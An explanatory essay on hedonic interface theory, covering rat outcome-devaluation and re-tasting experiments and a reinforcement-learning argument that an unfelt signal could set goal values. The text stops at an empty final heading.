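# Hedonic interface theory and whether felt affect guides action

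## How to tell whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome

Hedonic interface theory is a proposal about what pleasure and disgust do for an animal. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed it from studies of rats working for food. An animal's bodily needs change from hour to hour, and its brain contains a system that chooses actions by their expected results. Dickinson and Balleine hold that conscious feeling carries information about the needs to this system. Kringelbach and Berridge (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, describe the idea as a "goal interface" between motivation and cognition. The main objection is that a learning algorithm could do the same job without feeling anything.

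Both positions assume that rats sometimes act for the sake of an outcome. Many psychologists denied this for much of the twentieth century, and the evidence against them comes mostly from one kind of experiment, the outcome devaluation test.

The test grew out of research on instrumental learning, in which food depends on what the animal does, as when a rat presses a lever and a pellet drops into a tray. In Pavlovian learning, the food depends on a signal instead, so a pellet follows a tone whatever the rat does. The rat still learns to respond, usually by going to the tray when it hears the tone, but as Nelson (2006) explains in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the response doesn't affect whether the food arrives. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, warn that a conditioned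 reaction, a habit and a goal-directed action can look almost the same even though quite different mechanisms produce them.

### Two explanations of a lever press

Edward Thorndike worked out the first explanation in the 1890s by shutting cats in puzzle boxes with food in view outside. A cat would claw, bite and squeeze at everything until it happened to work the device that opened the door. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped away and the cat got out faster, yet Thorndike saw no sign that it understood why the device worked. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes his Law of Effect as the principle that a satisfying consequence strengthens the connection between a situation and the movement the animal made in it. Under this law, the cat learns to make a particular movement in the box but learns nothing about the food. Such a response is a habit,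 which a stimulus triggers because reward followed the response there before, regardless of the reward's present value.

Edward Tolman thought this left out something obvious, which is that animals have expectations. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash and on the tenth run found sunflower seed, which they like less. On the eleventh run they slowed down, and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever had sunflower seed. This looks like disappointment, but the rats had met the poorer food in the maze, at the end of a run. Blaisdell points out that in maze experiments of this sort, the new outcome might have altered the running directly, through the mechanism Thorndike described.

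Those on Tolman's side of the argument hold that a lever press can be a goal-directed action. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) define such an action in terms of a belief and a desire. The rat represents that pressing causes pellets, and it currently wants pellets. The strength of that desire is the pellets' goal value, which much of the literature calls "incentive value". "Belief" and "desire" here are two pieces of stored information that combine to produce an action, and the definition leaves open whether the rat is aware of either.

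Ordinary training cannot separate the two explanations, since on both of them a rewarded rat will press more.

### The devaluation test

To test whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the food it earns, the experimenter changes the food's value after training. The rat first learns to press for a particular food. Then, with the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes that food less appealing, typically by letting the rat eat it and soon afterwards injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimenter repeats this until the rat refuses the food. Letting the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test also works. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing earns nothing, and counts the presses.

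If the rat presses the lever out of habit, it should press as much as before, because reward strengthened the connection when the food was good and nothing has changed it since. If the rat presses in order to get the food, it should press less from the start of the test. The rat has never received bad food for pressing, so to press less it must combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

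The details of the procedure protect that inference. If the rat fell ill in the test chamber, the chamber itself might become unpleasant and the rat might do less of everything there. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* therefore gave rats saccharin to drink in a different room from the one with the levers, and repeated the pairing with lithium until drinking had fallen by more than 80 per cent. The test is run in extinction, without pellets, because spoiled pellets would punish each press, and punishment weakens habits too. Many experimenters add a rewarded session at the end, in which the pellets do arrive, to check that the aversion took hold. A rat that kept pressing through the extinction test may never have learned to dislike the food.

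The first attempts at the test with freely pressing rats all failed. Adams and Dickinson succeeded in 1981. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived for free. Adams and Dickinson then removed the lever and used illness to turn some rats against the earned pellet and others against the free one. In the extinction test, as Perez and Dickinson recount, the rats turned against the earned pellet pressed less than those turned against the free one. Every rat had been ill and had gone off a food it used to eat in that chamber, so the groups differed only in whether they had earned that food by pressing.

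The devalued group did not stop pressing altogether. Dickinson later wrote that some remaining pressing "appeared to be impervious to outcome devaluation", and speculated that it was habit (quoted in *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*). Butterfill (2022) concludes in *Lecture 02* that "habitual" and "goal-directed" properly describe processes, and that both kinds of process can drive the same action. If so, we should expect pressing to drop only partially.

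Colwill and Rescorla (1985) strengthened the case by training each rat on two actions. Pressing a lever earned one of two foods, sugar solution or pellets, and pulling a chain earned the other. The researchers then paired one food with a mild toxin. In the test, Blaisdell reports, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food and kept up the other. A general loss of motivation, whether from illness, reduced appetite or fear of the chamber, would have reduced both actions, so the rats must have remembered which action earned which food. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) found the same selectivity without poison. They trained rats on two levers, one for a salty solution and one for a lemon-flavoured one, then gave them an hour to drink their fill of one flavour just before the test.

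A sceptic could still suspect a Pavlovian effect. The lever and the chain are in different places, so each place might signal its food, and the rat might just move towards the signal for the food it still likes. A second kind of test helps address this doubt by changing the relation between action and outcome while leaving the outcome's value alone. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment by Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith in which rats pressed two levers for pellets. Sugar solution then began to arrive for free, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had already earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to hold back on the lever that delayed the sugar. Both levers still delivered pellets, so attraction to places where food turns up does not easily explain the difference.

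### What practice does

In the same experiment, rats given 360 rewards per lever kept pressing the lever even though pressing it lost them sugar. Adams had found the equivalent with devaluation in 1982. He let rats earn either 100 or 500 pellets, one per press, and then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, the 100-pellet rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it, but the 500-pellet rats pressed just as much either way. When pressing earned pellets again in a later session, the rats with the aversion cut back in both groups, so the 500-pellet rats had kept pressing in the extinction test even though they had learned to dislike the pellets.

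Adams's follow-up experiments, which Nelson also reviews, do not fit very well with the idea that repetition turns actions into habits. Some rats made as many presses as the 500-pellet group but earned only 100 pellets. They stayed sensitive to devaluation if they had trained over two days but lost the sensitivity if they had trained over ten. Rats that received most of their pellets in a chamber with no lever also became insensitive, even though they had made comparatively few rewarded presses.

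The schedule on which presses produce food also affects whether devaluation reduces pressing. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance *n* of producing food, so the rate of food *Y* is proportional to the rate of pressing *B*: *Y* = *nB*. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so once the rat presses faster than food becomes available, extra presses bring it almost no more food. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) matched the two schedules, first for the chance that a press would produce food and then for the rate of food. In both cases, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson take this to show that a rat learns what its pressing does from the correlation it experiences between how much it presses and how much food it gets. They also note that the failed experiments before 1981 had all used interval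 schedules.

The same idea may explain why Colwill and Rescorla found that even extensively trained actions stayed sensitive to devaluation. Their rats could make more than one response, and Dickinson and colleagues argued in 1995 that switching between responses keeps exposing the rat to the correlation between each response and its food, because the first food stops coming when the rat switches to another response. Kosaki and Dickinson later trained rats on interval schedules with either one lever or two, and only the two-lever rats were sensitive to devaluation. However, *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) presents evidence of insensitivity in a task with two responses.

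Brain lesions give a better reason than any of this to believe in two processes rather than a single one that becomes less sensitive with practice. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighbouring parts of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex before training, and later devalued the food by letting the rats fill up on it. According to Nelson, whose thesis Killcross supervised, damage to the upper part, the prelimbic cortex, removed goal-directed control. These rats ignored the food's value after extended training and also after limited training, when intact rats still respond to it. Damage to the lower part, the infralimbic cortex, prevented habit from taking over, so the rats stayed sensitive to the food's value even after extended training. Coutureau and Killcross (2003) then inactivated the infralimbic cortex in rats that were already overtrained, and their pressing became sensitive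 to the food's value again. These rats had evidently kept the knowledge that pressing brought that food, but it had stopped controlling their behaviour. Yin and colleagues found a similar division deeper in the brain, in the dorsal striatum, where damage on the outer side preserves goal-directed control and damage towards the back of the inner side abolishes it.

In the studies described so far, goal-directed action comes first and habit develops later. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports a different order. Iguchi and colleagues trained 32 rats to press a lever on an interval schedule that delivered pellets about once a minute. They tested separate groups after 2, 8 and 16 daily sessions, and tested the last group again after 31. Before each test, a rat had free access for an hour to either the training pellets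 or ordinary chow. Filling up on the pellets reduced pressing after 16 sessions but had no reliable effect after 2, 8 or 31. The result after 31 sessions is what one would expect of a habit, but the early pressing was not habitual in the ordinary sense. When offered a second lever that had never delivered food, the two-session rats pressed both levers without a clear preference, whereas the 31-session rats kept almost entirely to the familiar one. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the early pressing was exploration.

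This result should be treated with caution because the groups were small and the beginners pressed less to start with, which left less room for a drop. Iguchi and colleagues also point out that other laboratories have found sensitivity after very little training, and that their albino strain may learn slowly. Still, the result shows an asymmetry in the test. A drop in pressing is good evidence that the rat is acting for the outcome, but the absence of a drop can mean habit, exploration, or that the rat plans but has not yet learned what the food is now worth. Dickinson and Balleine built their theory on the last of these possibilities.

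### Reaction and feeling

None of these experiments measured whether the rats felt anything. A hedonic reaction is an animal's positive or negative response to an outcome on contact with it. In rats, it shows in the movements of the mouth and face when a taste reaches the tongue. Burton and Balleine describe how these movements become more positive once experimenters have paired the taste with nutrients that a hungry rat needs. Felt affect is a reaction or emotion that the animal consciously experiences, and a hedonic reaction might occur without it. Kringelbach and Berridge argue that pleasure has many nonconscious components, and that one can study pleasure in animals without first deciding whether they are conscious.

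A rat passes the devaluation test if it knows which food its action brings and the stored value of that food has fallen. The test does not show what lowered the value. The cause might be nausea that the rat consciously felt, disgust at the next mouthful, or a bodily signal that changed the stored value without any experience. A planning program that looks up a number for each outcome before it acts would also pass once someone had lowered the relevant number. Burton and Balleine hold that hedonic experience generates goal values, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

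Failing the test is just as uninformative about whether an animal feels anything. Adams's overtrained rats pressed a lever for pellets they had come to dislike, so their reaction to the pellets, whether felt or not, was not controlling their pressing.

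## Dickinson and Balleine's view that feelings tell an animal what to want

A rat that fell ill after drinking sugar water may go on pressing a lever for it, because the rat has not yet learned what sugar water is now worth. Dickinson and Balleine proposed a theory of how the rat learns this, first in a 1998 chapter about consciousness as the interface between affect and cognition. *Hedonics: The Cognitive–Motivational Interface* (Dickinson and Balleine, 2010) restates the theory as an answer to the puzzle of why animals feel anything at all.

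Natural selection acts on what animals do, so feelings can matter to it only through behaviour. The obvious explanation is that feelings motivate behaviour, so animals eat because food is pleasant and pull away because a burn hurts. Dickinson and Balleine think this begs the question. Taste receptors and pain fibres already carry signals about food and injury, and hunger, thirst, hormones and body temperature already adjust those signals. In principle, the signals could drive behaviour directly, without any feeling. Some people conclude that conscious experience is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on what the animal does. Dickinson and Balleine assume that psychological processes have biological functions, and they find that conclusion "most unsatisfactory". They propose that feeling connects two parts of the mind that work on different principles.

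### Watermelon in Palermo

The idea goes back to a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson came across a market square in Palermo with stalls full of watermelons. Later, thirsty in the afternoon sun, he went looking for the square, found it after some wrong turns, and ate watermelon for the first time. He found it delicious. A couple of days later, thirsty again, he walked back the same way. The sight of the sliced melon made him feel sick for a moment, but he remembered how good it had tasted and dismissed the feeling. Then he tasted the melon, found it disgusting, and has not knowingly eaten watermelon since.

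A few years later, Dickinson learned about taste aversion while studying psychology and worked out what had happened. A single pairing of a new flavour with sickness can turn an animal against the flavour, even if the sickness starts an hour or more after the taste. He then remembered being horribly sick on the evening of that first watermelon, after too much red wine. Aversions form more readily to new flavours than to familiar ones, so he went off the melon and not the wine.

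Taste aversion explains the disgust but not why he walked back to the square. By then he already had the aversion, yet he strongly wanted watermelon. Dickinson and Balleine attribute the walk and the disgust to two different systems. The walk depended on a belief about the route and a desire for melon. The gagging and spitting were reflexes, which the illness had altered without changing the desire. On their account, the desire changed only when he tasted the melon and felt disgust at the same moment. They think that if he had not felt the disgust, or had not cared about it, he would probably still look for watermelon on hot days.

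Dickinson's sickness at the stall doesn't fit this reading well. He saw the melon, felt sick, and went on wanting it, although perceiving the food while feeling disgust is supposed to remove the desire. Perhaps the feeling was too faint to outweigh a vivid memory of the taste. But a holiday memory is weak evidence, and Dickinson and Balleine admit that he might have gone back to the square for some other reason. They therefore gave rats much the same experience.

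### The experiment with rats

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain the reasoning behind the original experiment, which Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, which they had not tasted before, in a single session. Some rats then received an injection of lithium chloride immediately. Others received the same injection after a delay, which made them just as ill but did not turn them against the sugar water. (In the 2005 version the delay was six hours.)

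Before the extinction test, Balleine and Dickinson divided the rats again. Half of each group drank sugar water in a separate cage, and the other half drank plain water. For the rats with an aversion, drinking the sugar water corresponded to Dickinson's second taste of melon, except that they drank it away from the lever. This is re-tasting: contact with the outcome, apart from the action, after its value has changed and before the test.

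The important feature of the design is that it used only one illness. In the 1981 devaluation experiment, Adams and Dickinson paired the pellets with illness several times, so by the second pairing a rat was already eating food that the first illness had turned it against. The standard procedure therefore unintentionally included re-tasting, and its results could not show whether the illness or the later contact had lowered the pellets' goal value. With one pairing, the rat drank the sugar water only before the illness, while it still tasted good. Keeping the training to one session also kept the flavour fairly new, which helps a single illness produce an aversion.

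Two accounts of how the illness affects the rat led to different predictions. In the first, the rat learns that sugar water signals sickness, much as a tone can signal food. If one pairing is enough for the rat to learn this, it should press less in the test whether or not it has tasted the sugar water again. The second account, from John Garcia's work on taste aversion, has two steps. Illness first creates a latent connection between the sugar water and the bodily processes of sickness. The rat then has to taste the sugar water again and learn from the unpleasant result that it is now bad. Dickinson and Balleine call this second step incentive learning, which is learning an outcome's goal value through direct contact with it in a given bodily state.

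The results matched the two-step account. Among rats with the aversion, those that had drunk only plain water pressed as readily as rats without the aversion, while those that had re-tasted the sugar water pressed less. A recent drink of sugar water was not enough to reduce pressing, because some of the rats with delayed illness also drank it before the test and did not cut back. Dickinson and Balleine report that the rats with the aversion that had kept pressing stopped immediately once they earned some sugar water and tasted it, so they had evidently had the aversion all along.

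A second measure in the same studies strengthens the case. To reach the sugar water, the rats had to push open a panel. According to Balleine and colleagues, the aversion reduced panel pushing whether or not the rats had re-tasted the sugar water. So a rat that had not re-tasted it would press the lever as usual but push the panel less. A weak aversion cannot easily explain the unchanged lever pressing, since the aversion was strong enough to reduce panel pushing.

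Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, describe two processes that would produce such a split. Stimuli associated with food affect an animal's responses according to its present needs, even if the animal has never had that food in that state of need. But the food's value as a goal changes only after the animal has had the food in that state. Panel pushing would depend mostly on the first process and lever pressing on the second. Robert Rescorla later found that rats cut back on an action after a single illness without tasting the food again, which does not fit this account.

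### The argument step by step

The claim about consciousness goes well beyond these results, and it rests on a longer argument. Dickinson and Balleine give it as continuous prose, but it has five main premises:

1. Animals have a reflex system that responds directly to bodily needs.
2. Some animals also have a cognitive system, which chooses an action by combining a belief about what the action will bring with a desire for that outcome.
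3. Bodily needs have no direct effect on the desires in the cognitive system.
4. Conscious experience supplies the missing link. When an animal perceives a food and feels delight or disgust at the same time, the cognitive system gives the food a goal value to match.
5. The stored goal value can then guide action without any further feeling.

The evidence for the reflex system comes mainly from movements of the mouth and face. Rats respond to a sweet solution with one set of movements and to bitter quinine with another set that expels it. Pairing sugar with illness changes the response to sugar from acceptance to rejection. Bodily need can change the response to a taste as much, without any learning. Rats normally reject a strong salt solution, but a rat that is short of salt accepts it on the first taste, before it could have learned that salt helps.

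Dickinson and Balleine offer what they call an evolutionary "just-so story" for the cognitive system, in which learning first evolved in the form that Thorndike described. Such learning is useful across a wide range of behaviour, and they note that artificial intelligence researchers have built powerful learning algorithms on the same principle. But it cannot adjust to a change in the value of an outcome until the animal makes the response and suffers for it. An animal that could work out what to do from its beliefs and desires could adjust without being punished first.

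Such an animal would have two different kinds of system. In the reflex system, connections grow stronger or weaker, and we can describe them much like any other physical mechanism. In the cognitive system, beliefs and desires are rationally related, and together they can make it sensible to press a lever. Dickinson and Balleine compare the cognitive system to a program in a high-level computer language, because you can learn little about the circuits that run it from its symbols. A lack of water in the body is not itself a desire for anything in particular, so something has to turn it into one.

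The size of this gap depends on whether ordinary associations could produce goal-directed action. Dickinson and Balleine think they could not. They cite a 2006 experiment in which rats seemed to reason about causes in a way that simple associative learning does not explain, though they accept that some readers will doubt it. They also mention an associative model from their own earlier work that they regard as viable, but set it aside because its problems are too technical for the chapter. This part of the argument is weak. If such a model works, bodily signals might change goal values through the same kind of connection that controls the reflexes, and there would be less need for a special link.

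The 1991 experiment is good evidence for a cognitive system, since the rats that had re-tasted the sugar water passed the devaluation test. It also suggests that bodily state and goal value are not directly linked, at least for lever pressing after one illness, since the aversion did not affect pressing until the rats had tasted the sugar water again. Experiments on hunger and thirst extend this finding to other needs.

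The experiment does not test whether the link is conscious. Dickinson and Balleine assume that the rats experienced their learned sickness response as nausea during re-tasting, but neither this experiment nor the earlier devaluation tests measured what the rats felt.

The experiment also leaves open whether the stored value is free of affect. The rats had no sugar water during the test, so they must have relied on memory, but remembering the sugar water might have made them feel sick again. Dickinson and Balleine answer with a later experiment, in which giving rats an anti-nausea drug at the time of the test made no difference. Dickinson himself avoids watermelon because he gives it a low value, and he doesn't know whether he would still find it disgusting.

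### A link that need not have been conscious

Even if the two systems do need a link, it need not involve feeling, as Dickinson and Balleine acknowledge. Their example is an industrial plant where a computer controls the pressure in a vessel. The pressure is a physical quantity and the control program works with symbols, so the plant needs a device that measures the pressure and sends the reading to the program. An ordinary pressure sensor with a digital output is enough. They accept that evolution could have produced a nonconscious transducer of the same general kind between the body's needs and the animal's goals, but they claim that it happened "as a matter of fact" to produce conscious experience instead.

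In the conscious version of Dickinson and Balleine's account, a flavour sets off motor commands in the reflex system, such as those for gagging. A neural process, which they call "mysterious" at present, turns these commands into a feeling of disgust. The feeling coincides with the perception of the flavour, and the cognitive system lowers the value of whatever the animal is perceiving. In their view, the feeling plays a causal role, because the animal assigns the food a low value based on how disgusting it is.

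Even with this concession, feeling could have the function of setting goal values. An unfelt signal might have done the same job, but a mechanical pump can also move blood around a body, and pumping blood is still the function of the heart. However, Dickinson and Balleine can no longer argue that the link must be conscious because nothing else would work. They need some other reason to think that a conscious link evolved.

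The Palermo story partly supports their view. It is hard to believe that Dickinson would have stopped wanting watermelon if the second taste had left him feeling nothing. But we would expect the same if a single process in his brain produced both the disgust and the fall in value, because in a case without disgust that process would probably have been missing too. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a case in which the sickness response occurs normally and only the feeling is absent.

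Another argument for the theory is that it gives pleasure a function. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the motivation that reward signals produce, from "liking", the hedonic reaction to the reward itself. Drugs that block dopamine weaken the effect of reward signals on lever pressing but don't change the mouth and face movements that indicate "liking". Dickinson and Balleine accept the distinction but point out that it leaves "liking" with no role in motivation. Their theory gives it one, since "liking" would tie the values of goals to the needs of the body. This is a fair argument that hedonic reactions matter, but a weaker one that consciousness does, because a hedonic reaction could tie values to needs without being felt.

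### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac had already proposed a motivational role for pleasure. An animal often has to choose between unlike things, such as a meal and a warm place to rest, so it needs a common scale to compare them, and Cabanac argued that pleasure is that scale. He showed that the pleasantness of a stimulus depends on the state of the body, an effect he called alliesthesia. Food, for example, is more pleasant when someone is hungry than when they have just eaten. He also found that people's ratings of pleasure predict their later choices.

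Dickinson and Balleine agree that the many kinds of pleasure and displeasure share a felt push towards or away from a thing, but they give pleasure a smaller part in choice. They hold that habits do not depend on pleasure, that signals of reward can make an animal more active without it, and that even a goal-directed choice does not require the animal to feel anything at the time. On their account, an animal deciding between food and warmth compares two stored goal values, which earlier feelings helped to set. If pleasure were the only currency, the animal would have to compare two feelings, real or imagined.

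They therefore describe two currencies, one affective and one cognitive, that are exchanged when the animal comes into contact with the outcome. A stored value can be out of date, as Dickinson's was when he walked back to the square, whereas on Cabanac's account one would expect the choice to change as soon as the melon became unpleasant to think about. Dickinson and Balleine also say that nonhedonic influences on value can enter choice through the cognitive currency, so felt affect is the source of a goal's biological value but not necessarily of all its value.

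### Is learning by experience too inefficient?

An animal whose goal values change only through experience will sometimes want the wrong thing. It may work for food that has become disgusting to it, or fail to work for food that it now badly needs. In *Interface Problems and the Role of Experience*, Butterfill objects that this delay in updating preferences would make cognition inefficient. Animal cognition is not typically inefficient, so Butterfill concludes that the proposal is probably wrong.

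Butterfill replies that a loose connection between the two systems has advantages. Hunger and aversion mostly keep an animal from harm, such as starvation, but because they do not dictate its preferences, it can also use what it has learned. People can pursue beneficial things that seem harmful, such as chemotherapy, and avoid harmful things that seem good, such as opiates. Dickinson and Balleine made a similar point in 1994, writing that incentive learning leaves goal-directed actions "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation".

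*An Interface Problem*, a set of Butterfill's slides, makes the idea of a loose connection more precise. Two motivational states match in a given situation if the actions they would cause are not too different. The theory has to explain why an animal's preferences usually match its bodily needs, and why this is no accident, but it does not have to show that they always match. Occasional errors, such as Dickinson's second trip to the market, are to be expected.

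Those errors also do less harm than the objection suggests. Dickinson lost some time and had one bad mouthful. The rats pressed a lever for nothing, and when the sugar water arrived they tasted it and stopped. In both cases the reflex system could reject the food at the mouth, so acting on an out-of-date desire wasted a trip but didn't lead to a poisonous meal. The harm would be greater if the trip were dangerous, or if a starving animal ignored a food because it had eaten it only when full.

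Chemotherapy is a less convincing example. If felt affect alone set goal values, a patient who feels sick after every session should want the treatment less each time. Many patients carry on because they believe it will keep them alive, so the example depends on values that come from beliefs about the future. Dickinson and Balleine allow for such values, but incentive learning does not produce them.

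Loose coupling also does not explain why consciousness is needed. According to Butterfill's slides, rats and people are aware of states such as hunger and revulsion because this awareness couples preferences to those states, but only loosely. A nonconscious signal could have the same effect if it changed the goal value only on contact with the food. The advantage of loose coupling comes from the delay and the independence of the two systems, and an animal could have both without feeling anything.

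### The 2022 version

Burton and Balleine keep most of the mechanism but describe it in terms of associations and brain circuits. Signals of hunger, thirst, pain and sickness act on what they call central motivational states, each of which responds to a particular kind of event, such as the arrival of nutrients or fluid. These states feed into two more general affective systems, one for good things and one for bad. When an animal eats something it needs, activity in the system for good things produces a reinforcement signal, which strengthens habits, and an emotional response. As it eats, the animal associates the food's taste, smell and other sensory features with this emotional response, and that association gives the food its goal value.

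Burton and Balleine's account still has no direct connection between the motivational states and the representation of the food that guides lever pressing. A change in bodily need affects that representation only through emotional feedback from contact with the food. Burton and Balleine also suggest that with learning a goal value can become more abstract and seem detached from its emotional origins, which is close to the earlier claim that stored values are free of affect. However, they describe associations at every stage rather than the beliefs, desires and rational inference of the 2010 chapter, and they drop the earlier argument that two incommensurate psychologies need a special medium to connect them.

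The theory's account of reflexes has also changed somewhat. The salt experiment had suggested that bodily need acts on an animal's reactions without learning. Burton and Balleine give learning a larger role in these reactions, and cite evidence that young rats eat too little the first time they go without food and only later learn to eat enough. They also suggest that the basolateral amygdala and the insular cortex, with connections to the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex, hold the values of outcomes, and that a network centred on the striatum holds the relations between actions and outcomes.

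Burton and Balleine say much less about consciousness than Dickinson and Balleine did in 2010. They still refer to "hedonic experience" and the "experienced values" of goals, and they say that a change in bodily state must become explicit through contact with the food before it can affect goal-directed action. But they do not claim that the emotional response has to be conscious. They mention conscious states only in a list of open questions near the end, where they ask whether the control of such states is organised similarly. The mechanism they describe would work the same way if the emotional response were a signal that the rat did not feel.

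## The view that a learning algorithm could do the same without feeling

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn by trial and error which actions lead to good outcomes. Researchers call such a system an agent, whether it is a program, a robot or an animal. After each outcome the agent receives a number, the reward signal, which measures how good the outcome was, and a learning rule uses this number to adjust later choices. The theory of these agents does not refer to feeling.

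A critic of hedonic interface theory can use this research to explain re-tasting. Any agent that plans ahead needs an estimate of how good each outcome will be. If it must learn these estimates from experience, a change in its body will leave them out of date until it encounters the outcome again. On this view, a rat that keeps pressing for a food it would now spit out is simply planning with an old estimate.

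### Stored action values and planning

The simplest agents keep one number for each action. The action value Q(a) estimates how much reward follows action *a*. When the agent takes the action and receives a reward *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards *r*:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The difference r − Q(a) is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in one update. If pressing a lever has a stored value of 6 and a press brings a reward of 8, an α of 0.5 raises the value to 7. Researchers call this way of choosing model-free because the agent keeps no record of what pressing brings. A lever that delivered sugar water would therefore have the same stored value as one that delivered equally rewarding pellets.

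A model-based agent, or planner, keeps two kinds of information. Its world model gives P(o|a), the probability that action *a* will bring outcome *o*. Its reward model gives r̂(o), an estimate of the reward that outcome *o* will bring. Before acting, the planner multiplies the two and adds up the results for all the possible outcomes:

Q(a) = Σ P(o|a) · r̂(o)

If a lever brings sugar water half the time and nothing otherwise, and sugar water has an estimated reward of 6, then pressing is worth 3. The planner corrects its reward model with the same kind of rule that the model-free agent uses for its actions:

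r̂(o) ← r̂(o) + α(r − r̂(o))

This rule changes the value of an outcome, not of an action, so the planner can apply it wherever it encounters the outcome, including in a cage with no lever. In terms of Perez and Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action, the world model supplies the belief and the reward model supplies the desire. The estimate r̂(o) is the food's goal value.

### Three agents become thirsty

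In an invented example, three hungry agents learn that pressing a lever always brings sugar water and pulling a chain always brings a pellet. Each food is worth 6 to them while they are hungry. The experimenter then makes them thirsty, which changes the true rewards to 8 for the sugar water and 1 for the dry pellets. Niv, Joel and Dayan (2006), in *A normative perspective on motivation*, likewise treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to what they are worth.

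The first agent is model-free and has stored a value of 6 for each action, so it has no preference between the lever and the chain. Suppose it now tastes both foods in a separate cage and receives reward signals of 8 and 1. Its rule leaves both action values at 6 because it has neither pressed the lever nor pulled the chain. To change them, it would have to earn the foods again. Niv and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about habits. They think habits can direct an animal properly only in the motivational states in which it trained. In a new state, they suggest, the animal's needs can make its habits more energetic without steering them towards the right outcome.

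The second agent is a planner that has to learn its reward model, which we can call the learning planner. It also starts at 6 and 6, because it has met both foods only while hungry. But one taste of each, with α at 0.5, changes its estimates to:

r̂(sugar water) = 6 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 7

r̂(pellet) = 6 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = 3.5

It can use these new values the next time it sees the lever and the chain, even though it has never earned either food while thirsty.

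The third agent, the informed planner, has direct access to the true reward function, which assigns a reward to each outcome given the body's current state. It values the lever at 8 and the chain at 1 as soon as it becomes thirsty.

| Agent | Value of lever and chain when thirsty, before tasting | After one taste of each food |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Learning planner | 6 and 6 | 7 and 3.5 |
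| Informed planner | 8 and 1 | 8 and 1 |

The agent needs a further rule to turn these values into behaviour. A common one, softmax, makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power βQ(a), where β sets how strongly the agent favours the better option. With β at 1, the learning planner chooses the lever half the time before tasting and about 97 per cent of the time afterwards.

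Burton and Balleine report that rats worked harder for sugar solution when thirsty only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Only the learning planner behaves this way. The informed planner also plans but doesn't need to taste anything, so planning alone does not explain re-tasting. The explanation is that the reward function, which responds to actual contact, is separate from the reward model the planner uses. A defender of hedonic interface theory could fairly reply that this separation is the theory's own idea, expressed numerically.

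However, there are reasons unrelated to consciousness to build an agent that learns a food's value by tasting it. A mechanism that responds to a taste on the tongue need not respond to an imagined taste. To value a food correctly without tasting it, the informed planner would need to know what the food contains and how those contents would affect the body in its present state. An animal that has eaten a food only once or twice is unlikely to know this, so it does better to try the food and keep a record of the result.

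The learning planner needs to keep a separate estimate, r̂(o, m), for each bodily state *m*. With a single number for each food, every change between hunger and thirst would overwrite what it had learned before. Dickinson and Balleine report in *Hedonics* that rats adjust to a shift between being hungry and being well fed if they have already eaten the food in the new state, and a planner with separate estimates can do the same. Keeping them takes more memory but no new kind of process.

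### Illness and an anti-nausea drug

The same arithmetic applies to taste aversion. Suppose the learning planner values sugar water at 6, then drinks some and falls ill, which changes the true reward from 6 to −6. The planner's estimate is still 6, so it keeps pressing. Its next taste lowers the estimate to 6 + 0.5 × (−6 − 6) = 0. If resting is also worth 0, pressing is now no better than resting. A second taste lowers the estimate to −3, which makes resting the better choice.

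This result assumes that the illness changes the planner's reward function but not its world model. The assumption is needed to match Balleine and Dickinson's rats, because a planner that added the sickness to its world model would stop pressing without another taste, and the rats did not. Nothing in the theory of planning requires this assumption, so the algorithm would not have predicted the rats' behavior.

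Suppose the planner receives an anti-nausea drug just before it tastes the sugar water again, and the drug raises the reward signal from −6 to 0. The new estimate is 6 + 0.5 × (0 − 6) = 3, so pressing is still worthwhile. If the planner instead tastes the sugar water without the drug and receives it only at the test, the drug has no effect, because the estimate is already 0 and the planner uses the estimate, not the reward function, to decide whether to press. Dickinson and Balleine report the same pattern in rats given the drug ondansetron, and count it in favour of their theory. The pattern supports their claim that the reaction at the time of tasting sets the goal value. But it does not favour a felt reaction over an unfelt one, because the learning planner produces the same pattern with a number in place of the nausea.

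Anyone can work through this example by hand, and no step depends on what it is like to taste sugar water. The example shows that a process we can describe completely without mentioning feeling can do the job that hedonic interface theory assigns to felt affect. If so, we cannot infer that a rat feels anything just because it needs to taste a food again before it changes its behaviour.

But the example does not prove that rats do the job without feeling. A shopkeeper adding up a bill in her head and a pocket calculator both follow the rules of addition and get the same total, though she is conscious of the numbers and the calculator presumably is not. In a rat, the −6 might be disgust that the rat feels. A functionalist, who thinks that a state is mental because of the role it plays, could add that a description of something that feels may leave out the word "feeling".

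### Models of re-tasting

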